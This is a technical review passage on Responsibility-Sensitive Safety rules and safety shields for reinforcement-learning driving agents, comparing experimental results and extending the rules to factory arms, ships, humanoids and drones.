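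Whether that matters depends on the learning algorithm. Off-policy algorithms can learn from actions that the current policy didn't choose. On-policy algorithms assume that recent data came from the current policy, so actions that the policy would almost never choose can disrupt them.

Krasowski and colleagues compared four ways of recording an intervention:

- the chosen action
- the chosen action with a penalty
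- the action carried out
- both the chosen action with a penalty and the action carried out

In their main test, which used a simulated drone and five learning algorithms, storing the agent's chosen action with a penalty gave the highest rewards and the fewest interventions for both replacement and projection. Storing the action carried out helped with projection but made replacement worse, perhaps because replacement changes actions more. Stabilising a drone is much simpler than driving in traffic, so these results are only a reasonable starting point. They warn that in other tasks an agent might find unwanted ways to avoid the penalty. For example, a driving agent could avoid every intervention by staying far behind other vehicles.

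The penalty serves a different purpose here than it did in 2016. Because the shield already prevents crashes, the penalty only has to teach the agent not to rely on the shield, so it doesn't have to be enormous.

When the agent has a fixed list of actions, masking avoids the question of what to store, because the agent can only choose actions that the car will carry out. Masking also leaves the agent less to explore. In the lane-changing study, agents needed one million training steps with the mask and three million without it. But the average step took 5.46 seconds with the mask and 0.112 seconds without it, because the safety layer had to plan and check a trajectory for every action. Overall, training took about 16 times as long with the mask.

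An agent trained with a mask may be dangerous without one. Krasowski and colleagues removed the mask from two trained agents and tested them on recorded motorway traffic. The agents collided in 23% and 27% of test scenarios, compared with about 1% for agents trained without a mask. The masked agents had never faced danger in training, so they had not learned to avoid or escape it. This is a strong reason to make the shield a permanent part of the vehicle, but it also means that a shield failure could do more harm than if the car had never had one.

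Adding the mask only after training worked well. The agents then caused no collisions and reached their goal as often as the better of the two masked agents. If all training takes place in simulation, engineers can add the mask at the end and save computing time. Training in real traffic requires the mask from the beginning.

### When no action is safe

As long as everyone stays within the assumed limits, a following car always has a safe action, because the mask allows an action only if the car can still brake in time afterwards. But it may have none if another driver breaks the assumptions. Suppose a car cuts in 20 metres ahead at 20 m/s. Even braking at 4 m/s² requires 25 metres, so all three actions fail the check.

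A crash may still be avoidable at that point, and the shield must select an action. The lane-changing agent hands control to a separate cruise controller that has its own safety proof. Wang and Althoff's system first tries the rest of its previous safe plan. If that fails, it tries an emergency manoeuvre to reduce the damage.

Pranger and Könighofer's tool calculates the risk of each action as the probability of reaching an unsafe state if the car takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. An action counts as safe if its risk is no higher than a threshold set by the user. If every action exceeds the threshold, the agent may choose only those with the lowest risk. In one of their code examples the threshold is 5%, so even an action that counts as safe may carry considerable risk. The tool can also assume that other road users always do the worst thing possible, which is closer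 to RSS.

For RSS, the natural fallback is the proper response together with any legal evasive manoeuvre. In the cut-in example, the car brakes, but no harder than a_max,brake.

### Why the decision step must fit within the response time

A shield can intervene only when the system makes a decision. If the front car brakes just after one decision, the rear car continues its chosen action until the next one. The RSS formula covers this delay only if it is no longer than the response time ρ.

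Suppose engineers calculate the safe distance with a response time of half a second, but the car decides only once a second. When both cars are travelling at 20 m/s with a gap of 40.4 metres, the shield lets the rear car accelerate. If the front car immediately brakes at 8 m/s², the rear car accelerates for a full second and reaches 22 m/s before it starts to brake. It then brakes at 4 m/s² and hits the stationary front car at about 11 m/s, or 41 km/h. It would have needed a gap of 56.5 metres to avoid the collision.

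The response time also has to cover sensing, computing and the time the brakes take to build up force. The worked example ignores these delays, so its half-second step uses up the whole response time. If the car kept accelerating for another 0.2 seconds before the brakes took effect, it would need a gap of 46.7 metres instead of 40.4 to accelerate safely. With a decision every 0.1 seconds, as in Mobileye's design and Zhang and colleagues' tests, a half-second response time leaves 0.4 seconds for these delays, and a slow safety check can use that up.

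Some actions last much longer than a decision step. In the lane-changing study, a lane change takes about two seconds, and the agent cannot abandon it partway through. The safety layer therefore has to verify the whole manoeuvre before it begins, because checking only the next half second would not be enough.

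## What have experiments with learning agents shown?

The most direct test of RSS around a learning agent is the junction study whose shield the previous section described. Zhang and colleagues trained the same kind of agent with a shield, with a penalty for danger, with both, and with neither, so their results separate the effects of the shield and the penalty.

### A junction without traffic lights

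The junction has four arms and no signs or signals, and drivers must give way to traffic from the right, as in Germany. CARLA simulated the physics of the agent's car, while a linked simulator, SUMO, controlled between one and ten other cars, all of which obeyed the priority rule. The agent could drive, creep or brake. It received its own speed and position, and the speed and distance of the five other cars nearest the junction. Each attempt to cross, called an episode, ended when the car reached its goal, hit something or reached the 60-second limit. Each agent trained for 20,000 episodes and was tested on 2,000.

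Before adding RSS, Zhang and colleagues looked for a good way to teach an agent the priority rule. A basic agent, which lost points only for crashes and taking time, collided in 10.9% of test episodes. Subtracting five points when the agent broke the rule helped somewhat. Rewarding it for every tenth of a second it complied helped much more, cutting collisions to 2.9%. They used this last agent as the starting point for the three RSS versions.

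| Agent | Reached the goal | Collided | Ran out of time | Broke the priority rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 88.6% | 10.9% | 0.5% | 33.3% |
| Penalty for breaking the priority rule | 93.3% | 6.7% | 0% | 26.5% |
| Reward for obeying the priority rule | 97.1% | 2.9% | 0% | 9.6% |
| The same reward, plus an RSS penalty | 88.2% | 11.7% | 0.1% | 28.2% |
| The same reward, plus an RSS shield | 96.4% | 0% | 3.6% | 4.5% |
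| The same reward, plus both | 98.6% | 0% | 1.4% | 2.6% |

Adding only the penalty roughly quadrupled the agent's collisions, from 58 to about 234 in 2,000 episodes. Zhang and colleagues explain that an agent already past the stop line kept losing points while it was in danger, so it learned to hurry across instead of waiting for the other car. This may not be the whole explanation, because the paper defines the penalty as applying only while the agent is not braking, so stopping would have avoided it too.

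The shield eliminated collisions in the test but made the agents more hesitant. The agent with only the shield ran out of time in 3.6% of episodes, while the agent without RSS never did. Combining the shield with the penalty reduced timeouts to 1.4% and gave the highest success rate. Both shielded agents learned faster than the others.

As with the mileage tests, a clean record does not mean the collision rate is zero. If the true rate were about 0.15% per episode, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no collisions in 2,000 episodes. The test cannot rule out a rate of about one collision in every 670 crossings, a number that a driver who crosses ten such junctions a day would reach in under ten weeks. The drop from 58 collisions to none is far too large to be chance, but 2,000 episodes are far too few to show that the shielded agent is safe enough for a real street.

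The conditions were also favourable. The agent's car never drove faster than 18 km/h, the other drivers respected its priority, and the RSS check read everyone's position directly from the simulator. The study did not test its shielded agents with the shield removed, so the zero result applies only to the agent and shield together. The agents may have learned to drive safely, or they may have depended on the shield.

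### When a learned safeguard did better

An older experiment was less favourable to RSS. In *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2020) compared two safeguards on the same driving policy in simulated motorway traffic. The policy kept the car in its lane and used the Gipps model, a standard formula for following another car, rather than learned behaviour.

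The RSS safeguard braked at 4 m/s² whenever the gap to the car in front was shorter than the safe distance. The alternative was a learned safeguard that simulated many ways the next nine seconds could unfold. It first estimated what would happen if the driving policy carried on, and took over only if another action looked clearly safer. Each safeguard was tested in 15,000 runs of up to 30 seconds, starting from the same traffic conditions.

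| | RSS safeguard | Learned safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Distance driven | 7,193 km | 7,206 km |
| Collisions | 61 | 54 |
| Collisions per 1,000 km | 8.5 | 7.5 |
| Hard braking per 1,000 km | 92.6 | 58.3 |
| Average speed | 56.2 km/h | 59.3 km/h |

These collision rates are high because Cao and colleagues made the other drivers aggressive to produce enough crashes to count. They then estimated the rate in normal driving by giving less weight to crashes whose circumstances were more common in the test than on real roads. This gave 8.0 collisions per million kilometres for RSS and 4.8 for the learned safeguard.

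The crash counts are so small that a difference of seven could easily be chance. The estimates for normal driving come from the same crashes, and a few heavily weighted ones could change them a lot. The difference in hard braking, 666 occasions against 420, is much more convincing.

RSS could not prevent every collision because the simulated drivers sometimes cut in from the next lane and then braked hard. At the average test speed, the safeguard's formula required a gap of about 16 metres, but the other drivers aimed to follow at only 5 to 8 metres. A driver might cut in 8 metres ahead at the same speed and immediately brake at 4 m/s². If the car behind brakes equally hard after the test's response time of 0.75 seconds, it needs a gap of almost 12 metres to avoid a crash, but it has only 8.

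The safeguard also covered only part of RSS. It checked only the car in front, not cars drifting in from the side, and it could brake but not swerve. Hard braking is also risky when other drivers follow so closely. Cao and colleagues say the learned safeguard avoided collisions with vehicles behind, which the RSS version did not account for.

The learned safeguard still relied on RSS. To avoid unnecessary interventions, Cao and colleagues allowed it to act only when the gap was already shorter than the RSS distance. Within that distance, it used its own predictions to decide whether to act. It estimated each driver's habits using the same mathematical models that controlled the simulated traffic, so it only had to find the right settings, an advantage it would not have on a real road.

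Cao and colleagues repeated the comparison with safeguards that could change lanes as well as brake. The learned safeguard had 43 collisions, against 66 for one that planned for the worst case and used the RSS distance as its trigger. When the driving policy could also change lanes, the figures were 78 and 106. The worst-case safeguard rarely changed lanes in an emergency, and Cao and colleagues suggest that it rejected some manoeuvres that would have helped. A disadvantage of planning for the worst case is that, when no manoeuvre is provably safe, the safeguard may rule out the one most likely to work.

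The experiments compare RSS with an alternative, but none included a run without any safeguard, so they do not show how many collisions RSS prevented.

### Fixed rules with a learned predictor

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Enhanced Safety for Autonomous Highway Driving* (Baheri, Nageshrao and colleagues, 2019) also combined a fixed safety rule with learned predictions. The agent drove on a simulated three-lane motorway with up to six other vehicles around it. If the agent came too close to another vehicle, the fixed rule replaced its action. A neural network trained on earlier drives also predicted the next few states, and during training the agent lost many points if any predicted state broke the rule.

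After 3,500 training episodes, Baheri and colleagues ran 3,000 tests. The agent with the predictor had noticeably fewer collisions than the agent with only the fixed rule, although both collided more often as traffic increased. Baheri and colleagues report the results in a chart without exact numbers and conclude that rules such as RSS are not enough in traffic where others behave unexpectedly.

But the rule they tested was not RSS. It requires

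gap − T_min × closing speed > minimum gap

where T_min is the shortest acceptable time to collision. Like other rules based on the time to collision, it makes no allowance for the front car braking. The experiment shows that a predictor can improve on a simple distance rule, and leaves open whether it would improve on RSS.

### A mask under disturbed observations

A safety check may fail if the agent has a distorted view of the road. He, Huang and Lv (2024) examined this in *Toward Trustworthy Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles* by training a second network to make small changes to the driving agent's observations that would alter its decisions as much as possible. The driving agent trained against these attacks and also had an RSS mask.

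The agents drove on a motorway in the SUMO simulator and had five possible actions: accelerate, slow down, hold speed, change lanes left, or change lanes right. He and colleagues trained each type of agent five times in moderate traffic and tested every trained agent in about 100 episodes per condition. The table gives the results for dense traffic, which the agents had not encountered in training. The collision figures are apparently averages per ten episodes.

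| Agent | Collisions without attacks | Collisions with attacks | Speed without attacks | Speed with attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3QN | 2.84 | 6.24 | 21.8 m/s | 10.1 m/s |
| PPO | 4.24 | 9.92 | 30.1 m/s | 8.0 m/s |
| SAC | 0.72 | 6.42 | 25.8 m/s | 10.0 m/s |
| OARL, trained against attacks | 2.18 | 1.58 | 31.7 m/s | 32.0 m/s |
| He and colleagues' agent, with RSS mask | 0 | 0 | 30.9 m/s | 30.6 m/s |

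The first three agents, which use standard learning algorithms, crashed in most episodes when attacked. OARL, which was trained on disturbed observations but had no mask, kept its speed but still crashed in roughly one episode in six. The agent with the mask had no collisions in light, moderate or dense traffic, with or without attacks, and was only slightly slower than OARL in dense traffic. Each condition had about 500 episodes, so its true collision rate in any one condition could still be as high as 0.6%.

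He and colleagues also tested the agents on a motorway slip road without retraining them. Under attack, their agent merged successfully every time, at an average of 24 m/s. OARL succeeded 99% of the time at 17 m/s, and the other agents succeeded between 87% and 94% of the time at 10 m/s or less.

The mask probably explains much of the safety improvement, since OARL had similar protection against attacks and still crashed. But the two agents used different learning algorithms, and He and colleagues never tested the mask on its own. They also do not make clear whether the attacks changed the distances the mask used or only the driving policy's inputs. The mask's task would be much easier if it had the true distances.

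The mask also departs from RSS in several ways. It uses the version of the following distance that Mobileye's researchers designed for gradual braking. For lane changes, it multiplies that distance by a safety factor instead of applying the lateral rules. When the car is too close to the one in front, the mask blocks acceleration but does not require braking, so the agent can hold its speed. The mask also blocks slowing down when the car behind is too close.

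A car with other cars close in front and behind can then neither accelerate nor brake. Under RSS, it would have to brake for the car in front, and the driver behind would be responsible for keeping a safe distance. The agent's clean record is therefore better evidence for a mask based on safe distances than for the RSS rules themselves.

A test with a real vehicle adds little on this point. He and colleagues installed the trained agents on a small, slow robot vehicle in an 8-by-8-metre laboratory space. The attacks began halfway through each drive. All the D3QN and SAC agents, four of the five PPO agents and one of the five OARL agents then turned off course, while all five of He and colleagues' agents drove straight on. The space contained no obstacles, so the mask had nothing to protect the vehicle from. The test shows resistance to disturbances on real hardware, and He and colleagues acknowledge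 that they leave theoretical guarantees of safety to future research.

### RSS as part of the reward

More recent research has also used RSS to shape what an agent learns, without blocking any of its actions. In *Balancing Progress and Safety*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to cross junctions without traffic lights in CARLA. The agents in the earlier studies received a list of other vehicles with their speeds and positions, but this one worked from a front camera and a laser scanner. Of these experiments, it is the closest to end-to-end driving, where a network turns raw sensor data into a driving decision. The agent chose a target speed and a position in the lane, and a conventional planner computed the path.

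Its reward included a penalty that grew as the car approached others. For a car following another, and leaving out the lateral part of the formula, the penalty is

1 / (1 + (gap / safe distance)⁴)⁴

where the safe distance comes from the RSS formula. The penalty is 1 when the cars touch, about 0.78 at half the safe distance and 0.06 at the full distance. Abouelazm and colleagues adapted other RSS distances for oncoming cars and stationary obstacles. For cars on crossing routes, though, they used the time to collision instead of the RSS rules for junctions.

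The table compares the agent with one trained on the same reward but without the risk penalty. Both drove through three junctions they had not seen in training.

| Traffic | Penalty | Reached the goal | Collided | Left the road | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | No | 64.0% | 35.5% | 0.2% | 3.26 m/s |
| Light | Yes | 73.1% | 19.6% | 7.3% | 3.47 m/s |
| Medium | No | 45.5% | 53.9% | 0.1% | 3.13 m/s |
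| Medium | Yes | 60.6% | 30.5% | 8.9% | 3.11 m/s |
| Dense | No | 36.3% | 62.7% | 0.0% | 2.91 m/s |
| Dense | Yes | 48.4% | 38.8% | 12.8% | 2.78 m/s |

The penalty cut collisions by roughly 40% in relative terms and hardly affected speed. But the agent also began to leave the road, which it had almost never done without the penalty. Abouelazm and colleagues call this a necessary trade-off between keeping a safe distance and finishing the task. "Necessary" seems too strong, since a car that swerves off the road to avoid another has still failed, and may hit someone on the pavement. In dense traffic, the combined rate of collisions and road departures fell from 62.7% to 51.6%.

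This penalty helped, while the one in Zhang and colleagues' study did harm, probably because this one changes gradually. An agent that backs off by a metre immediately loses fewer points, so it can learn which direction is safer. Zhang and colleagues' agent lost the same 0.1 points per step however great the danger was. The tasks, sensors and other rewards also differed, so the comparison cannot confirm that the gradual change made the difference. Even with the better penalty, the agent crashed in one out of five episodes in light traffic, a rate that would be unacceptable for a shield.

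*PALCAS* (2026) applies a similar approach to lane changes. Roadside units learn to advise connected cars on speed and lane choice, and part of their reward depends on whether the cars keep the longitudinal and lateral RSS distances. As in Abouelazm and colleagues' work, RSS influences what the system learns but does not restrict its actions.

### What the protection cost

The four experiments that used RSS distances around a driving policy or in its reward are difficult to compare directly.

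| Study | Test | How it used RSS | Effect on collisions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Junction in CARLA and SUMO | Shield that brakes | From 2.9% of episodes to none | 1.4% to 3.6% of episodes ran out of time, up from none |
| Cao and colleagues | Aggressive motorway traffic in their own simulator | Safeguard that brakes | 8.5 per 1,000 km, against 7.5 for a learned safeguard | About 5% slower than the learned safeguard, with 59% more hard braking |
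| He and colleagues | Motorway in SUMO | Mask, combined with training against attacks | None, against 1.6 to 9.9 per ten episodes for other agents under attack in dense traffic | 2% to 4% slower than OARL in dense traffic |
| Abouelazm and colleagues | Junctions in CARLA, from camera and laser data | Penalty | From 62.7% to 38.8% of episodes in dense traffic | Left the road in 12.8% of episodes, up from none |

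In these tests, protection reduced speed or completed journeys by a few per cent. That is less than one might expect from rules that assume the worst, but the reduction depends strongly on the parameters. Cao and colleagues assumed that the front car would brake no harder than the car behind, at 4 m/s². With their values, two cars at 20 m/s need a gap of about 21 metres. Abouelazm and colleagues' values would require about 41 metres at that speed, although their agent drove at no more than 6 m/s. Requiring longer gaps on the motorway would probably have caused even more braking.

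A more serious weakness is that neither Zhang and colleagues nor He and colleagues compared RSS with a simpler shield. An unprotected agent that crashes often is easy to improve on, and other safety checks also greatly reduce crashes. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) tested a shield that is not based on RSS. It replaces an action if the car would come too close to another vehicle, and becomes stricter in heavy traffic or when earlier risks have used up a safety budget.

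With the shield, the average collision rate across four tasks in the simulator highway-env fell from 8.2% to 0.7%, even though the shielded cars often came closer to other vehicles than the unshielded ones did. Comparing this kind of shield with RSS on the same agent would show how much the more elaborate RSS formulas add. Their main advantage is the proof behind them, which counting collisions does not measure.

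Two other recent studies of safe learning are less close to RSS than they sound, and neither result is evidence for or against it. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic*, built a mask that plans each manoeuvre in advance and removes it if the planned path conflicts with the predicted paths of other vehicles. Teng, Li and Huang (2026), in *CARGO*, trained several cars to merge together and reported 56% fewer crashes in heavy traffic than the best competing method. Their method calculates each car's "responsibility", but this means its share of the avoidable risk, and the safety cost depends on collisions and the time to collision.

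### End-to-end driving and language models

Researchers have also used RSS for tasks other than controlling the driving policy. *SafeCast* (2025) builds RSS distances into a network that predicts how other vehicles will move, and estimates those vehicles' acceleration and braking limits from their past movements. *ScenePilot* (2026) generates dangerous scenes for testing automated cars. It finds the standard RSS distances too conservative for this purpose and derives shorter ones from what the vehicles can physically do.

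Experiments that put an RSS shield around the newest driving systems are harder to find. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026), a study of models that turn images and text into driving actions, notes that recent end-to-end methods lack an explicit safety layer while driving. It also argues that RSS and similar checks would miss some of these models' mistakes, because those checks measure only distances and speeds. For example, a model that misunderstands an instruction to turn left may turn right while keeping a safe distance from everyone. The study therefore tested a separate monitor that checks whether the model's actions near junctions conflict with the intended direction.

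An RSS shield could still prevent such a car from causing a crash while it follows the wrong route. But the shield would need reliable positions and speeds for the surrounding vehicles, and a network that maps camera images directly to actions may not produce them. The car would then need a second perception system for the shield.

Planners based on large language models raise a similar problem. These models choose a manoeuvre from a description of the traffic, and *SanDRA* (2025) found that most such systems either leave the choice unchecked or rely on fixed rules, a second language model or simple measures of danger. *SanDRA* instead checks the choice with reachability analysis before the car carries it out. According to the paper, nobody had previously integrated formal verification into a language-model planner in this way. RSS could in principle also check these choices, since a shield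 does not depend on how the planner reached its decision, but the RSS experiments described here used much simpler agents.

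## Can the same rules govern robots that are not cars?

The general form of an RSS rule, a condition paired with a proper response, is not specific to roads. Eberhart and colleagues describe it as a contract that treats each vehicle as a black box, whatever software it runs. Most of what a rule needs is also available for other robots. For example, a warehouse robot has a response time and brakes, and engineers can assume a maximum speed for the people around it.

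Guaranteed braking can be hard to determine, even for a train. Feng and colleagues extended their train shield to tracks of unknown slope. Gravity works against the brakes downhill, so the shield has to subtract the effect of the steepest possible slope from the braking it relies on. Suppose the brakes alone slow the train at 1 m/s² and a 2% slope could reduce that by 0.2 m/s². At 20 m/s, the train then needs 250 metres to stop instead of 200. The shield reduces this extra distance by measuring the train's actual acceleration. It also assumes that the slope changes gradually, so a measurement in one place limits how steep the track can be a little further on.

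### Without lanes or right of way

RSS measures distances along and across a lane, and a robot crossing a station concourse has no lane to define those directions. It could use the RSS rule for open areas, which compares whole trajectories, but it would then need everyone's position in two dimensions. Distance ahead is hard to judge with a single camera, so a designer may be tempted to rely on sideways distance alone.

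*Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (2026) tested a rule that stops a robot whenever a pedestrian is within a set distance sideways, however far ahead that person is. The test used annotated positions from recorded scenes to exclude camera errors. The rule missed none of 73,026 unsafe events, as expected, since a person who is near the robot is also near it sideways. But with a threshold of half a metre, only 7.5% to 20% of its stops were justified. Across all the thresholds, the robot stood still for 22% to 52% of the time with nobody inside the threshold.

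Right of way is harder to replace, because most places where robots work have no agreed rules about who goes first. The sea is an exception, because the international collision regulations (COLREGs) set such rules. When two powered vessels are on crossing courses, the one that has the other on its starboard side must keep clear. The second vessel must hold its course and speed, but it has to act if the first can no longer prevent a collision alone. This is close to the RSS idea of a proper response backed up by a duty to take evasive action.

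The regulations are much less precise than RSS, though. They require a vessel to act "in ample time" without giving a figure. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) notes that many of the provisions are ambiguous and were written for human crews. It also cites an analysis of 513 collisions in which violations of the regulations were the largest contributing factor.

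Krasowski's thesis, *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), translates marine traffic rules into temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must be true over time. A verification step then restricts a learning agent to actions that comply with the rules. The thesis, which includes the ship study *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (2024), reports that this approach guarantees safety during and after training. Krasowski's agents typically learned about as fast as agents that received safety information only through their reward, or faster. The guarantee covers the rules as Krasowski formalised them, and a maritime court might interpret a term such as "ample time" differently.

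### RSS for humanoids

Few published versions of RSS itself cover drones, ships, robot arms or mobile robots. The most prominent plan to extend it comes from Mobileye, which agreed in January 2026 to buy Mentee Robotics, a maker of humanoid robots, for $900 million. The announcement (Mobileye, 2026) lists RSS among the technologies that will provide a foundation for "defining, verifying, and enforcing safe behavior" in humanoids, but it gives no safe distance, proper response or parameter for them. In an article that September, Mobileye (2026) called RSS foundational "for automotive applications" and described no equivalent for its robots.

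A car needs to avoid touching anything, but a humanoid has to pick up cups, open doors and perhaps help somebody out of a chair. It could do none of these tasks under a rule that treats all contact as a collision. Roboticists have not agreed on a replacement. At a July 2026 workshop, *Rethinking What It Means to be "Safe" for Generalist Robots*, researchers were still asking which assumptions a formal definition of safety should make.

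### The distance rule for factory robots

Factories had a distance rule for robots near people before Mobileye published RSS. Robotics 24/7's *Rethinking robotic safety* names ISO 10218-1:2025 and ISO 10218-2:2025 as the main standards for industrial robots, with ISO/TS 15066:2016 as supplementary guidance on robots that work alongside people. The guidance includes speed and separation monitoring, which requires the robot to keep far enough from a person that it can stop before they touch.

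*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) sets out the terms of the required gap:

S_p = v_h·(T_r + T_s) + v_r·T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Here v_h is the person's speed towards the robot and v_r is the robot's speed towards the person. T_r is the robot's reaction time, T_s its stopping time and S_s its stopping distance. C is the distance a hand or arm could reach in before the sensors detect it, and the two Z terms allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

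Suppose a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards an arm that is moving towards them at 1 m/s. The arm reacts in 0.1 seconds, then takes 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop.

- The person covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 metres before the arm has stopped.
- The arm covers 0.1 metres before it starts to brake.
- It covers another 0.15 metres while braking.

The gap must therefore be 0.89 metres before margins. Adding the margins from *Distributed Virtual Model Control*, which are 8 centimetres for C and 2 centimetres for each measurement error, brings it to 1.01 metres. Most of the distance comes from the person's movement, so the gap depends heavily on the assumed walking speed. According to *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021), a robot that doesn't monitor the person's speed has to assume 1.6 m/s.

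That survey also gives an example for a UR10e, a common collaborative arm, with a gap of only 0.236 metres before adding some of the margins. This looks too low because the calculation has the arm stopping from 5 m/s in 0.1 seconds within 5 centimetres. An arm braking steadily from that speed for 0.1 seconds would travel 25 centimetres, which would make the gap about 0.44 metres.

*Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) describes a real work cell without barriers, where the robot stops when a person comes within about 0.8 metres and works without restriction when the person is more than 1.55 metres away. The system measures these distances from the robot's base, so the limits have to include the reach of the robot's arm, which can be much closer to the person when outstretched.

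### From a minimum gap to a speed limit

Engineers can also turn the formula round and ask how fast the arm may move at the current distance. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) uses it this way to plan paths. If S is the current distance and the arm can brake at a_s, solving for the arm's speed gives

v_max = √(v_h² + (a_s·T_r)² + 2·a_s·(S − C)) − a_s·T_r − v_h

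The arm in the example brakes at about 3.3 m/s². Leaving out the margins, its limits are as follows.

| Distance to the person | Highest speed towards the person |
|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 1.63 m/s |
| 0.89 m | 1.00 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0.52 m/s |
| 0.3 m | 0.23 m/s |
| 0.16 m | 0 m/s |

This can serve as a shield for a learning arm. If the agent chooses to move at 1 m/s towards a person half a metre away, the shield reduces the speed to 0.52 m/s, much as projection reduced a car's acceleration earlier. The reaction time has to include the interval between decisions, as it does for a car. Researchers have already studied provably safe deep reinforcement learning for robot arms near people, in a study cited by *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024).

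In *Distributed Virtual Model Control*, a robot arm moves as if springs and dampers connected it to the person's hand, with a stronger push away when the hand approaches quickly. Like a penalty in reinforcement learning, a virtual spring can make violations rarer but doesn't rule them out. The experimenters tuned the springs and recorded how long the arm spent closer than the required gap. They assumed that people would approach at only 0.8 m/s, because the workspace was small. With steady braking, their other values give a required gap of about 0.35 metres at that speed and 0.53 metres at 1.6 m/s.

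ISO/TS 15066 has a second method, power and force limiting, which permits contact if it is gentle enough. The limit depends on the part of the body, which the calculation treats as a spring. Suppose a body part can tolerate 150 newtons and has a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre. It can then absorb 150² / (2 × 25,000) = 0.45 joules. If the effective masses are 10 kilograms for the robot and 40 for the person, the arm may hit that part at up to about 0.34 metres per second. RSS has no equivalent method, and a humanoid that handles people would need one.

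### Who has to stop?

Speed and separation monitoring makes the robot alone responsible for avoiding a collision. The person has no proper response to carry out and may keep walking at full speed until the arm has stopped. Under RSS, the other party is also expected to respond by slowing down.

The shared duty makes the required gap longer here, even though the person is also expected to stop. With the RSS paper's half-second response time and 2 m/s² limit for pedestrians, a person walking at 1.6 m/s could cover 2.74 metres before stopping. The arm needs another 0.25 metres, so it would have to start responding at about 3 metres instead of 0.89. The gap is longer because RSS requires that the two never touch, even after the robot has stopped, while the factory rule only requires the arm to be stationary by the time the person reaches it. Walking into a stationary arm may cause a bruise, which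 is tolerable in a factory, but hitting a stopped car on a motorway would not be.

Both rules fail if people move faster than assumed. For someone jogging at 4 m/s, the gap in the example would have to be 1.85 metres, and an arm that kept a gap of only 0.89 metres would still be moving when it touched the person.

### Learning how much each party does

People share the effort differently depending on the situation. *Towards Data-Driven Synthesis of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts* (2021) gives the example of a driver who has to move briefly into the oncoming lane because the road is blocked. Whether that is responsible depends on the context, which a fixed rule may not capture. The alternative is to infer from recordings how much each party usually does.

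In *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*, Cosner, Chen, Leung and Pavone allocated responsibility for safety using control barrier functions, which limit how quickly a safety margin may shrink. An ordinary barrier function limits the combined effect of everyone's actions. Their "responsibility-aware" version divides that limit between the parties, and the division can change with the scene.

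A simplified example shows how such a division works. Two robots approach each other in a corridor, 5 metres apart, and each wants to travel at 1.5 m/s. They must stay at least 1 metre apart, which leaves a margin of 4 metres. If the margin may shrink by at most half its size per second, the closing speed must not exceed 2 m/s. At their preferred speeds the robots would close at 3 m/s, so they must slow down by a combined 1 m/s.

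| Division of the effort | First robot slows by | Second robot slows by | Closing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half each | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s | 2.0 m/s |
| 80% and 20% | 0.8 m/s | 0.2 m/s | 2.0 m/s |
| Each does everything | 1.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| Each leaves 80% to the other | 0.2 m/s | 0.2 m/s | 2.6 m/s |

Any division keeps the robots within the limit as long as the shares add up to at least 100%. The third row is the worst-case approach, which is safe but slower than necessary. In the last row, each robot makes a reasonable-sounding assumption about the other, and together the robots break the limit.

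Cosner and colleagues learned the division from real driving data. They report that the method worked for controlling a vehicle safely and for analysing unsafe driving afterwards, and that it avoids the excessive caution of worst-case assumptions. However, the recordings show what drivers usually do, while the guarantee depends on the least that a particular driver will do. If most drivers give way at a merge, a car that has learned the average behaviour will slow down too little for one who does not.

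*Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions* (2024) extends the question to any number of agents. It looks for a set of shares, one per agent, that explains how people behave around each other while avoiding collisions. One difficulty is that a share depends on what each person wanted to do, which the recording alone may not show. A robot travelling at 0.7 m/s in the corridor has given up 0.8 m/s if its intended speed was 1.5 m/s, but only 0.3 m/s if its intended speed was 1 m/s.

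*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility*, a 2025 study of how one agent's movements restrict the actions open to others, objects to both approaches. It argues that RSS can assign responsibility wrongly when a vehicle departs from its proper response in a way that turns out to help other road users. It also argues that responsibility-aware barrier functions do not model responsibility in the philosophical sense and so cannot assign it for past events, which contradicts Cosner and colleagues' claim about analysing unsafe driving. The disagreement is partly about what "responsibility" means, since a learned share describes who usually makes room, not necessarily who should.

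### When stopping is not safe

All these rules fall back on stopping, which some machines cannot do. A fixed-wing drone has to keep moving to stay in the air. Its fallback could be to fly in a circle of radius v² / (g·tan φ), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and φ is the bank angle. At 20 m/s and 45 degrees, the radius is about 41 metres. If the drone takes half a second to respond, it travels another 10 metres before turning, so it would need at least 51 metres to avoid a wall straight ahead, even if it could bank instantly.

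The inductive proof of RSS might still work if "has stopped" were replaced by "is circling in clear air". But a stopped car takes up only its own length, while the drone needs a circle 82 metres across. Other aircraft would have to stay out of that circle, which is a much greater burden than avoiding a parked car. The drone's battery will also run out, so the fallback must include a place to land.

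A walking robot needs power to stop without falling. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the company learned this with its humanoid, Digit. An early version had a safety controller outside the robot, and the robot fell over if communication failed, so the safety system created a new hazard. Agility later put a safety controller on board and added a category 1 stop. In this kind of stop, as heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains, the motors keep their power until the robot has come to a stop without falling.

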